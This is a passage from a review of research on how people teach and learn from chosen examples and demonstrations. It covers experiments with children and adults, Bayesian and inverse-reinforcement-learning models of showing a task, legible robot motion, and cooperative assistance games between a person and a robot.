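The second experiment avoided that problem. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 cards, each with a line on it, and picked three to teach someone how long the lines tend to be. Nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one, whereas a random draw would most often give three medium ones. The experimenters then showed three cards to each of 84 other people. Some saw a teacher's choice and others a random draw. In both cases, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had picked the cards and others that the cards were random. People who thought a teacher had picked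 the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines as belonging to the set. A teacher would presumably have shown a much longer line if such lines belonged. The experimenters used the same sets of cards with both explanations, so this is the best evidence of the three that people's conclusions depend on how they think the examples were chosen.

The third experiment was about cause and effect. Suppose someone switches on feature 1 of a device twice, and features 2 and 3 come on both times. Feature 1 may cause both of the others, or it may cause feature 2, which causes feature 3. A teacher who wanted to show the chain would have used her second turn to switch on feature 2, so the repetition suggests that feature 1 causes both. Learners who believed a teacher was choosing the actions favoured that answer more than learners who thought they were watching someone explore. The students who acted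 as teachers also chose much as the model predicted, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97.

The model fitted the learners less well. Even adults, then, don't always draw the full conclusion from a teacher's choice of examples. Those who went straight into learning showed two of the three predicted effects in the rectangle game and two of the four in the causal task. Those who had played the teacher first showed every predicted effect in both tasks. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught can remember which examples suit which idea instead of working it out afresh.

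Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, found that the model doesn't fully capture how people teach. They asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of coloured beads by making a single ten-bead necklace. Suppose the patterns are three greens, two oranges, and two greens followed by an orange. A necklace of seven greens and then three oranges contains all of them, but it also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns. A necklace of three greens, two oranges, three greens and two oranges fits 46 wrong sets. The model favours the first necklace, and people also made simpler necklaces than chance would produce.

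When 295 other people tried to work out the patterns, they did better with the model's necklaces than with random ones, and best with necklaces that people had made. Human teachers seem to expect learners to read a necklace from left to right, and the model fitted the teachers' choices best once Ham and colleagues added that expectation. The basic model assumes that teacher and learner consider the same hypotheses and start with the same beliefs, but people evidently also share other habits that help them understand each other's examples.

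### The toy with four functions

If children reason this way, a lesson should make them less curious about whatever the teacher didn't show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011) with a toy made of coloured plastic pipes. One tube squeaked when a child pulled it out of another. The toy also had a pad that played notes, a mirror inside a pipe, and a hidden button that turned on a light.

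The experimenter introduced the toy to 85 children, aged four to six, in one of four ways. In the taught condition, she said she was going to show how her toy worked, and made it squeak twice. In the interrupted condition, she did the same, but then broke off, saying she had to go and deal with something. In the naive condition, she said she had just found the toy, then set off the squeak as if by accident and repeated it. In the baseline condition, she only looked at the toy with the child. She then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

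| | Taught | Interrupted | Naive | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time playing (seconds) | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Different kinds of action | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The taught children explored least on every measure, and their differences from the other groups combined were statistically significant. The naive group played only slightly longer than the taught group but tried more things and found more. The interrupted group is the most informative comparison. Those children heard the same words and got the same friendly attention as the taught group, so neither can explain the whole effect. But unlike the taught children, they had reason to think the experimenter might have had more to show.

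In a second experiment, with 64 children, some only overheard the lesson. Children taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions, those who overheard another child being taught found 0.75, and those who overheard their parent being taught found 1.31. Children who watched the experimenter squeak the toy for her own enjoyment found 1.00. This fits the model, because a listener can learn from what a teacher leaves out only if the pupil knows about as much as the listener does. A teacher might skip something that an adult already knows but a child doesn't. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that the children may have paid less attention to a parent's lesson than to another child's, although both groups learned about the squeak equally well.

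A child who is taught about the squeaker therefore learns it at once but is less likely to discover the light. The child's reasoning was sound, and it led to a false conclusion only because the experimenter deliberately left out three functions. Bonawitz and colleagues think that whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the teacher. A teacher who knows all four functions and has time to show them leaves the child little to find, but even that teacher can't show something that nobody has discovered yet. The researchers suggest that letting children explore before the lesson may help.

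Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tried something similar with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy, also with four functions. For some children, the experimenter demonstrated a function and said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" Others heard the same sentence only after finding a function by themselves. Both groups later spent just over half their playing time on that function. But the children who had watched a demonstration tried 4.4 kinds of action, while those who had found the function themselves tried 5.8, close to the 6.1 or 6.2 in the groups that didn't hear the sentence.

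The model can explain this. If the child found the function, the adult didn't choose it over the others, so her showing nothing else is little evidence that there are no others. But the evidence that the sentence does no harm after a discovery is weaker than those averages suggest. Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children who couldn't or wouldn't find a function, which probably left keener explorers in the discovery groups. When they pooled the groups, children who had heard the sentence tried fewer things.

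A teacher can also weaken the effect by changing the wording. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, children copy needless steps less closely after hearing "this is how she always does it" than after hearing "this is how we do it".

### Children as teachers

Children also choose examples for other people. Shafto and colleagues describe a study by Rhodes and colleagues in which six-year-olds had to teach someone a fact about dogs, for instance that dogs have a four-chambered heart. The children could show three Dalmatians, or a Dalmatian, a collie and a golden retriever. They tended to choose the mixed set, which makes it clear that the fact isn't only about Dalmatians.

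Gweon, Shafto and Schulz (2018), in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, studied how much children choose to show. Each toy had 20 identical buttons, only three of which played music. Each child tried four of these toys and then had to show one to an Elmo puppet. Elmo had watched some of the children try the other three toys, so he knew that most of the buttons did nothing. For the rest, Elmo had never seen such a toy. The experimenter explained that Elmo didn't speak English, so the children couldn't just tell him.

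Five- and six-year-olds pressed all 20 buttons for 70 percent of the uninformed Elmos but only 25 percent of the informed ones. Four-year-olds did so 40 percent of the time in both cases. Each percentage is based on 20 children.

A teacher can safely leave out what the learner would guess anyway. Few people expect a plastic pipe to light up, so a child who is shown only the squeak can assume that the other pipes do nothing, as the children with the squeaking toy did. Most people do expect buttons to work, so someone who sees three buttons play music may well conclude that all 20 do. To prevent that mistake, a helpful teacher also has to press the 17 that do nothing.

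The basic model doesn't explain why a teacher would stop at three buttons for the informed Elmo, because pressing the other 17 would still remove a little doubt. The model also has to include the effort of pressing them. Gweon and colleagues found that children consider this effort when judging other teachers, too. In another experiment, children chose whether they would rather learn from a puppet that pressed every button for its pupil or one that pressed only the working buttons. When the pupils already knew about the duds, 62 percent of 92 children chose the puppet that pressed only the working buttons, compared with 38 percent of another 92 children when the pupils didn't know.

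Inferential social learning is an account of human learning that brings these findings together. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023) describe it in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* and propose it as a guide for building machines. On this account, people learn and teach using the same everyday understanding of what others believe and want, and of how much effort an action takes them. A learner uses it to work out why someone showed a particular thing, and to rate a teacher lower for leaving out something important. A teacher uses it to predict what the learner will conclude. Stanford University's *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find* describes an experiment in which children tried two toys and then chose which one to teach to someone else. The children considered how rewarding each toy would be for the learner and how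 hard it would be to learn.

Children seem to learn from a teacher in this way much earlier than they can teach, which is a little awkward if both roles depend on the same ability. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz cite research in which even two-year-olds inferred from a lesson on one function that a toy had no others, yet the four-year-olds in their own study didn't adjust a lesson to what Elmo knew. The button task may have been too hard, since Pueschel and colleagues (2023) cite work in which four-year-olds did fit their teaching to the learner's knowledge. It is also possible that two-year-olds rely on something simpler than reasoning about the teacher's mind.

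### How infants might recognise teaching

A learner can draw these stronger conclusions only if it can tell that someone is teaching. Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, argue that human communication evolved partly to pass on general knowledge, and that infants come prepared to receive it. They claim that infants are sensitive to signals that someone is addressing them, that they then expect that person to refer to something, and that they tend to take what they learn as true of a whole kind of thing, not just of the object in front of them.

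Csibra and Gergely call such signals "ostensive". *Meaning as mentalization* (2024) lists three: eye contact, responding to the baby in turn, and the sing-song way adults talk to infants. Even newborns prefer sing-song speech and faces that look straight at them, according to *Neural Responses to Multimodal Ostensive Signals in 5-Month-Old Infants* (2013).

Natural pedagogy and the Bayesian model deal with different parts of the learner's inference. Shafto and colleagues explain that their model is about the likelihood, the probability that a teacher would choose these examples. The bias towards general knowledge belongs in the prior, P(h), because it is an expectation about what sort of thing people teach. A learner could well have this bias and also reason about how the teacher chose the examples.

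A hiding game with ten-month-olds provides evidence for the theory. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A, and the baby finds it there. Then the adult hides it under container B, in plain view, and babies often still reach for A. Topál and colleagues found that babies made this mistake more often when the adult called their name and looked at them while hiding the toy. On the natural pedagogy account, a baby who gets those signals takes the game for a lesson and learns that toys belong under A. *Social cognition* (2008) describes another experiment, in which infants readily copied an adult who switched on a light with her head if she had first made eye contact, but hardly any did so if she hadn't.

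Much of the dispute has been about whether infants look where an adult is looking. In the first study, 6.5-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after eye contact or infant-directed speech, but not after an eye-catching animation laid over her face. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (2020) also cites a successful replication with infants in Vanuatu, which makes it less likely that the effect depends on Western parenting.

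Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found a signal that worked without addressing the baby. An adult looked into the baby's eyes, shivered while looking down, or just looked down, before turning towards an object. Six-month-olds followed her gaze after the eye contact and after the shiver, but not when she had only looked down. The researchers conclude that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false, and that anything that grabs the baby's attention may be enough. The animation in the earlier study should also have grabbed attention, but perhaps it didn't work because it covered the adult up, while a shiver draws attention to her.

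*Do the Eyes Have It?* (2021), a systematic review, found only a few studies that directly compared eye gaze with other ways of getting an infant's attention, and their results were inconsistent. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (2021) points out that infants can learn to follow a gaze without understanding anyone's intentions. A baby could learn that there is often something interesting where adults look.

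The shiver result is strong evidence against the idea that young infants follow a gaze only when someone addresses them. It is much weaker evidence on the more distinctive claim, that they take a lesson to be about a whole kind of thing. An attention account might also explain the hiding game, since a baby who watched container A more intently could have a stronger habit of reaching for it. That account would less easily explain why preschoolers explored less after a lesson to another child than after the same lesson to an adult.

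Qiu and Moll (2022) instead object that natural pedagogy leads researchers to treat children almost entirely as receivers of teaching, when children also teach and learn from each other. By preschool age, children also no longer depend on the signals the theory emphasises. In the experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues, children went on exploring when an adult made eye contact with them but then broke off, and explored less when they overheard a lesson to another child. Bonawitz and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation, because natural pedagogy is a theory about infants, and children may learn later that a lesson addressed to someone else can still be useful.

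## The difference between doing a task and showing it

Someone who demonstrates a task has to teach through the same actions that get the task done, whereas someone who picks cards for a lesson uses them only to teach. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is only making dinner washes her hands after handling the raw meat. If a novice is watching, she may make sure he sees her do it, so that he learns to keep raw chicken away from other food.

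Their model applies the Bayesian account of teaching to whole sequences of actions, which they call trajectories. The learner has to work out the demonstrator's reward function.

### From doing to showing

The model consists of three probability distributions, each built on the one before. For a trajectory j and a reward function R, they are:

P_doing(j | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R)

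P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

A demonstrator who is only doing the task follows the Boltzmann model. The observer uses IRL to infer the reward function, assuming that the demonstrator is only doing the task. A demonstrator who is showing the task favours trajectories that would lead this observer to the right reward function. The calculation leaves out the further rounds of mutual reasoning in the model by Shafto and colleagues, so the demonstrations are meant for a literal learner.

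The algorithm runs in this order:

1. For each candidate reward function, the computer works out how good every action is in every state, and turns those values into a Boltzmann policy.
2. It lists the trajectories to consider. Each must start in the right place, stay within a maximum length, and have more than some minimum probability under at least one of the policies.
3. It calculates the probability of every listed trajectory under every reward function.
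4. It uses Bayes's rule, with all reward functions equally likely at first, to find what an observer would believe after each trajectory.
5. It raises the observer's belief in the true reward function to the power α, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The limits in step 2 are necessary because an agent that can walk in circles has endlessly many trajectories.

Ho and colleagues prove that showing a task differs from doing it even on a grid three squares wide and two high. In this example, the demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. She can reach X in two steps by either the outer route (left, then up) or the inner route (up, then left). The table's probabilities for doing the task are invented, and its other values follow from them.

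| Route | Doing, goal X | Doing, goal Y | Observer's belief in X | Showing X, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer, to X | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Inner, to X | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Inner, to Y | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.0002 |
| Outer, to Y | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.04 | less than 0.0001 |

Someone who wants X and is only doing the task has no preference between the two routes. But people heading for Y might reach X by mistake. They often start by going up, and one slip then takes them to X by the inner route. The outer route would take two slips, so it is better evidence that someone wants X. An observer's belief in X is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.02), or 0.96, after seeing the outer route, and 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.10), or 0.81, after seeing the inner one. The fifth powers of these beliefs are about 0.80 and 0.36, so a demonstrator who is showing X takes the outer route about 69 percent of the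 time and the inner one about 31 percent.

P_showing does not include the reward for reaching X. With α = 5 this makes no practical difference, but with α = 1 the demonstrator would end up at Y about 11 percent of the time while trying to teach about X.

### What people do when they show

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 59. Each player moved around a grid with three possible goals. The experimenters told every player where the reward was. Players in the Do condition earned a bonus for reaching it, while those in the Show condition earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

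A player could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also led to the goal in the lower right corner, so the model favours going up first. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often players entered from the side the model favours. Players who were showing the task entered from that side 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 times for players who were doing it. Even the less informative route ended at the goal, so a partner could have learned the answer from the last step alone.

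Players in the Show condition also swerved more on the way to the lower right goal, which the model hadn't predicted. They changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 in the Do condition. Ho and colleagues suggested, after seeing the results, that the swerving was meant to signal a direct approach.

The second experiment tested how people teach something that will be useful in a different setting. Again 60 people took part, and the analysis covers 58. A yellow goal tile was worth 10 points and white tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. All players knew which colours were safe. Those in the Show condition also knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

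A player who takes the shortest way to the goal may never touch a safe orange tile, and then an observer learns little about orange. Suppose that an orange tile and a white one would serve equally well, and that β in the Boltzmann model is 1. A player steps on orange half the time if it is safe, but only 12 percent of the time if it costs 2 points. One step on orange then raises the observer's belief that it is safe from 50 to 81 percent. If the player has the same choice again and takes orange each time, the belief rises to 95 percent and then to 99. That gives a demonstrator a reason to walk back and forth over tiles for no practical purpose, and many of the players did so:

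| Average in the second experiment | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Revisits to a tile | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Random wandering could also produce loops, but the showing model fitted these players better than a model of someone doing the task carelessly.

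The two groups earned the same total reward. This is less impressive because the game had no penalty for extra steps, so players could loop over safe tiles without losing points.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recordings to a standard IRL algorithm, which makes the same assumption as the model's observer. It still recovered the true rewards more accurately from showing than from doing, although the paper reports no significance test for this comparison. The advantage makes sense because the model's demonstrator chooses her actions with a literal observer in mind. An engineer could therefore benefit from asking people to show a task, even if the algorithm doesn't account for teaching.

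### Do human observers learn more?

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, tested the same recordings on people. The recordings were 464 demonstrations from the tile game, half of them from the Show condition. Each new participant watched one demonstration and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told some participants that the player knew about them and was trying to teach them.

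Watching a Show demonstration multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Knowing that the player was trying to teach multiplied them by 1.14, which was only just statistically significant. So most of the benefit came from what the player did rather than from the observer knowing why.

The 2018 paper also repairs the missing reward term. The demonstrator now earns the ordinary reward of the task plus a bonus for each improvement in the observer's belief:

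R_show = R + κ × (belief in the true task after the step − belief before it).

The number κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. If κ is 40, stepping on a tile that loses her 2 points is worthwhile when it raises the observer's belief by more than 5 percentage points. She plans ahead with this combined reward, so she can judge when a loop has shown the observer enough and she should finish. Unlike the earlier model, the new one can also handle actions with uncertain results.

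Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, used that ability in a new game. (The paper also reports the earlier tile game, but apparently with the same 58 players, which makes that part a reanalysis, not a replication.) Players now lost one point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. In some rounds the jumpers were strong and worked three times in four, and in others they were weak and worked one time in four. Of the 80 players, 41 had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

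Players who were showing jumped more often, which any demonstrator might do to let the partner count successes and failures. They also took more risky jumps, where a failure would land them on red. A risky jump teaches the partner more than a safe one only if the partner thinks about the player's reasons and infers that she probably wouldn't try to jump over a red tile unless she expected to clear it. In the simulations, only a demonstrator who assumed the observer would reason this way took extra risky jumps. The players' extra risky jumps are the best evidence in the series that people plan demonstrations around an observer's understanding of their intentions, and players took them in a game where showing could lose them points.

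Another 320 people watched the jumping game. Show demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers that the player was trying to teach them had no effect. The researchers think this may be because having only two possible answers left little room for improvement.

The observer's interpretation seems to matter more when an action has no other obvious purpose. Ho and colleagues apply their model to an experiment by Butler and Markman in which children watched an adult who was tidying up put a wooden block down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The researchers then gave the children similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the adult had said "Look, watch this" than if he had put the block down by accident, or deliberately but without addressing the children. Three-year-olds showed no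 such pattern.

A literal observer would see putting the block on the paperclips as a small error in tidying. If the adult was communicating, the odd move had a purpose, and the child has good reason to think that blocks of this kind are magnetic. The model reproduces the pattern, but Ho and colleagues applied it to results they already knew.

### Legible and predictable motion

Roboticists face a related problem when a robot works beside someone who needs to know what it is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer work out the goal quickly.

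On the small grid, both routes to X are equally predictable, since someone going there is equally likely to take either. The outer route is more legible because its first step reveals the goal. A robot reaching for one of two neighbouring bottles usually can't be both predictable and legible. People expect it to take the straight path, but for most of the way that path could lead to either bottle. Swinging the hand wide, away from the other bottle, makes the goal clear early on, but the movement is longer and less natural.

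Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, treat the observer as someone who expects efficiency. For each possible goal, she compares the effort of the path so far, plus the best way of finishing it, with the effort of going straight there. The probability of a goal falls exponentially with the waste. If the path so far would waste 0.2 units of effort on the way to the right-hand bottle and 1.2 on the way to the left-hand one, the right-hand bottle is e (about 2.7) times as likely, which gives it a probability of 73 percent. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score for legibility, an average over the whole movement of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal:

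Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger near the beginning of the motion, so a legible robot has to lead the observer to the right belief early. The demonstrator in Ho's 2016 model cares only about what the observer believes at the end.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea with videos of a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person. Participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points for answering correctly sooner. They averaged 6.75 points with legible paths and 5.73 with predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for guessing at random times. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

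One reason may be that people disagree about what a robot would naturally do. Participants didn't find HERB's "predictable" path any more predictable than the legible one. When the researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach, each gave a different path. One person thought the hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another thought HERB would move one joint at a time.

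Exaggeration also has a limit. In an experiment with 297 people, legibility improved as the researchers let the path depart further from the efficient one, and then levelled off. They then showed 90 people only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think that the hand was heading for neither object. The model leaves out this possibility, because its observer chooses from a fixed list of goals. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that legible motion generally helps, and some of them found that people also give more informative feedback in response to it.

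### Choosing which demonstrations to give

A teacher can also perform the task as usual and choose which demonstrations to give. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) developed an algorithm that picks the most informative set of demonstrations, and tested it on navigation tasks. They also used it to write instructions for human teachers on how to choose examples, and a user study found the instructions helpful.

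*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats choosing demonstrations as a set-cover problem, which means finding the fewest items that together cover everything on a list. Here the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent and glasses broken, and the learner has to find the weights. Each choice in a demonstration rules out some possible weights. If a person spends three extra minutes to save a glass, a broken glass is at least as bad to her as a three-minute delay. If she won't spend ten minutes to save one, it is at most as bad as a ten-minute delay. A third demonstration in which she spends one minute to save a glass adds nothing, because the first already implies it, so a good teacher would leave it out.

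The items on the list are the constraints that determine which reward functions would make her behaviour optimal. Finding the smallest set of demonstrations that covers them all can take too long, so the usual method is greedy and repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most new constraints. By a standard result, for any given number of demonstrations, the greedy choice covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as many constraints as the best choice.

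The best set of demonstrations depends on how the learner learns. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) sets up a similar covering problem for a learner that clones behaviour, but each demonstrated action rules out policies that would have acted differently in that state, whatever the reason for the action.

These two methods fix all the demonstrations in advance. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that adapts each one to the learner's progress. The teacher picks the demonstration with the highest ratio of its probability under the teacher's policy to its probability under the learner's current policy. Suppose a drive along an empty road has a probability of 0.5 for the teacher and 0.4 for the learner, while a drive around a parked car has 0.3 and 0.03. The ratios are 1.25 and 10, so the teacher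 demonstrates the drive around the parked car.

The rule applies to both IRL and behaviour cloning. For one common kind of IRL learner, Yengera and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the learner approaches the target at a steady proportional rate. The teacher doesn't need to know how the learner updates its policy, but it does need to know what the learner would currently do. The theory assumes the teacher has this knowledge, but in practice the teacher must test the learner repeatedly to get it.

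### What could go wrong outside the grid

In the tile game, the demonstrator knows which eight reward functions the observer is considering. Someone loading a dishwasher in front of a robot has no such list. She may take great care to show that wood stays out when none of the robot's candidate reward functions depends on material. The 2016 algorithm also quickly becomes computationally demanding, since it has to compare every trajectory on its list, on top of the planning that IRL already requires.

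A teacher can learn to show a task without going through such a list of trajectories. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), an artificial tutor gets one reward for achieving its goal and another when it can predict that goal from its own trajectory. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trains teachers similarly and pairs them with literal learners and with pragmatic ones that adapt to the teacher's demonstrations. In both papers, programs teach other programs, and the tutor still has to distinguish its goal from a known set of others.

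Behaviour cloning has a different problem with demonstrations meant to teach, because the learner copies the teaching actions as if they were part of the task. Suppose a player steps back from a tile and returns to it three times, to show that the colours around it are safe, and then walks on to the goal. The recording contains the same state four times, with the action "go back" three times and "go on" once. A policy cloned from it will go back three times in four whenever it reaches that tile, averaging three pointless loops each time it does the task. The player stopped looping because she thought her observer had understood. The policy's state doesn't include what an observer has understood, or whether there is one, so neither can affect when it stops looping.

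Ho and colleagues point out that if the learner will only repeat the same task in the same place, the best demonstration is simply to do the task and let the learner copy it. When a cloning learner has to handle new situations, it is safer to show it ordinary performances from many starting points, as the selection algorithms do.

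## Teacher and learner as partners in one game

A person who shows a robot how to load a dishwasher usually wants clean dishes too, and the robot could help with them while it learns. Ho and colleagues' models cover only the teaching and stop at what the observer believes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treated teaching and doing the task as a single game, which later papers mostly call an assistance game.

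The players are a person and a robot who act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. The game begins with a random draw of θ. Both players know how likely each value is, but only the person sees the result. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions and see what the other did.

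The reward includes no bonus for teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach only because a robot that knows more about θ will earn more reward for both of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee to explain how the game differs from ordinary IRL. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot's objective is always to satisfy her. IRL also assumes that she makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching. It therefore excludes useful things she might do for a learner, such as showing it where the spare coffee is, and it doesn't let the robot ask what a button does.

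### Why an expert shouldn't act as if alone

Suppose a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A person who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she preferred, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each. For someone with θ = 0.49, who very slightly prefers staples, the totals are:

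| She makes | Value of her items | Robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. So expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even one that uses IRL, which assumes the demonstrator behaves expertly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour.

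They also ran a simulation on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A robot watched a demonstration, inferred the rewards by IRL, and then acted alone from a random starting point. For each of 500 random reward functions, the researchers compared an expert demonstration, which collected as much reward as possible, with an instructive one, which gave up some reward to visit a mixture of places that would help the robot estimate the rewards correctly. In one example with two valuable areas, the expert demonstration went straight to the better one and stayed there, while the instructive one visited both.

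The robot did better after instructive demonstrations on all three measures, including how much reward it lost by not knowing the true reward function. This held whether the rewards depended on 3 features of the map or 10. A program generated both kinds of demonstration, so the test measures what a robot could gain from being taught, not how people behave. The evidence that people depart from expert behaviour comes from the experiments on showing and doing.

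The robot also learned better when it expected the teacher to make some mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions with the same best path.

Finding the best pair of policies is hard, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to the simpler problem of planning for a single agent that can't see part of the state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). The robot can forget the details of what the person did as long as it keeps its current belief about θ. But this solution requires both players to settle on their policies beforehand, and we can't program the person to follow one.

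### A pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly coordinated person with one who makes mistakes but takes the robot's beliefs into account. Their model has two equations:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

The first is the Boltzmann model again, except that Q now depends on b, the robot's current belief about what the person wants. An action has a high Q if it gets the work done or leads the robot to help in the right way. The second is Bayes's rule, where b′ is the new belief.

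As in the model by Shafto and colleagues, each equation depends on the other. Fisac and colleagues solve them by working backwards from the end of the task, finding probabilities at each step that satisfy both. The result is a pedagogic person, who considers what the robot will learn from her actions, and a pragmatic robot, which interprets her actions with that in mind.

In their example, a person wants to make soup, but the robot at first thinks she wants salad. Both need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do, and the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the person waits. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it doesn't work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make that clear, so it infers from her waiting that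 she wants soup. The person does the same things with both robots, but only the pragmatic one finishes the soup.

With four possible recipes, the simulated teams made the right one this often:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who ignores the robot's beliefs, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

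In each row, the robot has the right model of the person, so the table compares two well-matched teams. It doesn't show how a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't teaching.

Even a well-matched team needs a shared convention. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the button that matches the object's colour and pressing the other button are equally good solutions to the game's equations, though people tend to settle on matching colours.

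### How an ambiguous action becomes informative

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

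Suppose the robot starts with a 20 percent belief in the wide shape, and the person puts her block at the side. The reasoning goes in four steps:

1. A person who ignores the robot's beliefs has to put her block at the side if she wants the wide shape. If she wants the tall one, either position is fine, so she chooses the side half the time.
2. A literal robot assumes that she is this person. Its belief in the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The tall shape is still more likely, so it puts the last block on top.
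3. A pedagogic person anticipates this. If she wants the tall shape, she puts her block on top, which rules out the wide shape and leaves the robot in no doubt. If she wants the wide shape, the side is her only hope.
4. A pragmatic robot expects her to reason this way, so it takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants the wide shape.

If the person always picks the better action, the pragmatic robot becomes certain. If she picks with β = 5 and assumes that the literal robot picks with β = 1, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape is about 71 percent.

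With the literal robot, the person can't get the wide shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Choosing more carefully doesn't help, because a single block at the side can't raise the robot's belief in the wide shape above one half if that belief starts below one third.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning finds the best pair of policies in any game where each goal has its own signalling actions and signalling carries no penalty. Finding that pair therefore takes little computation in these games, which isn't true of assistance games in general.

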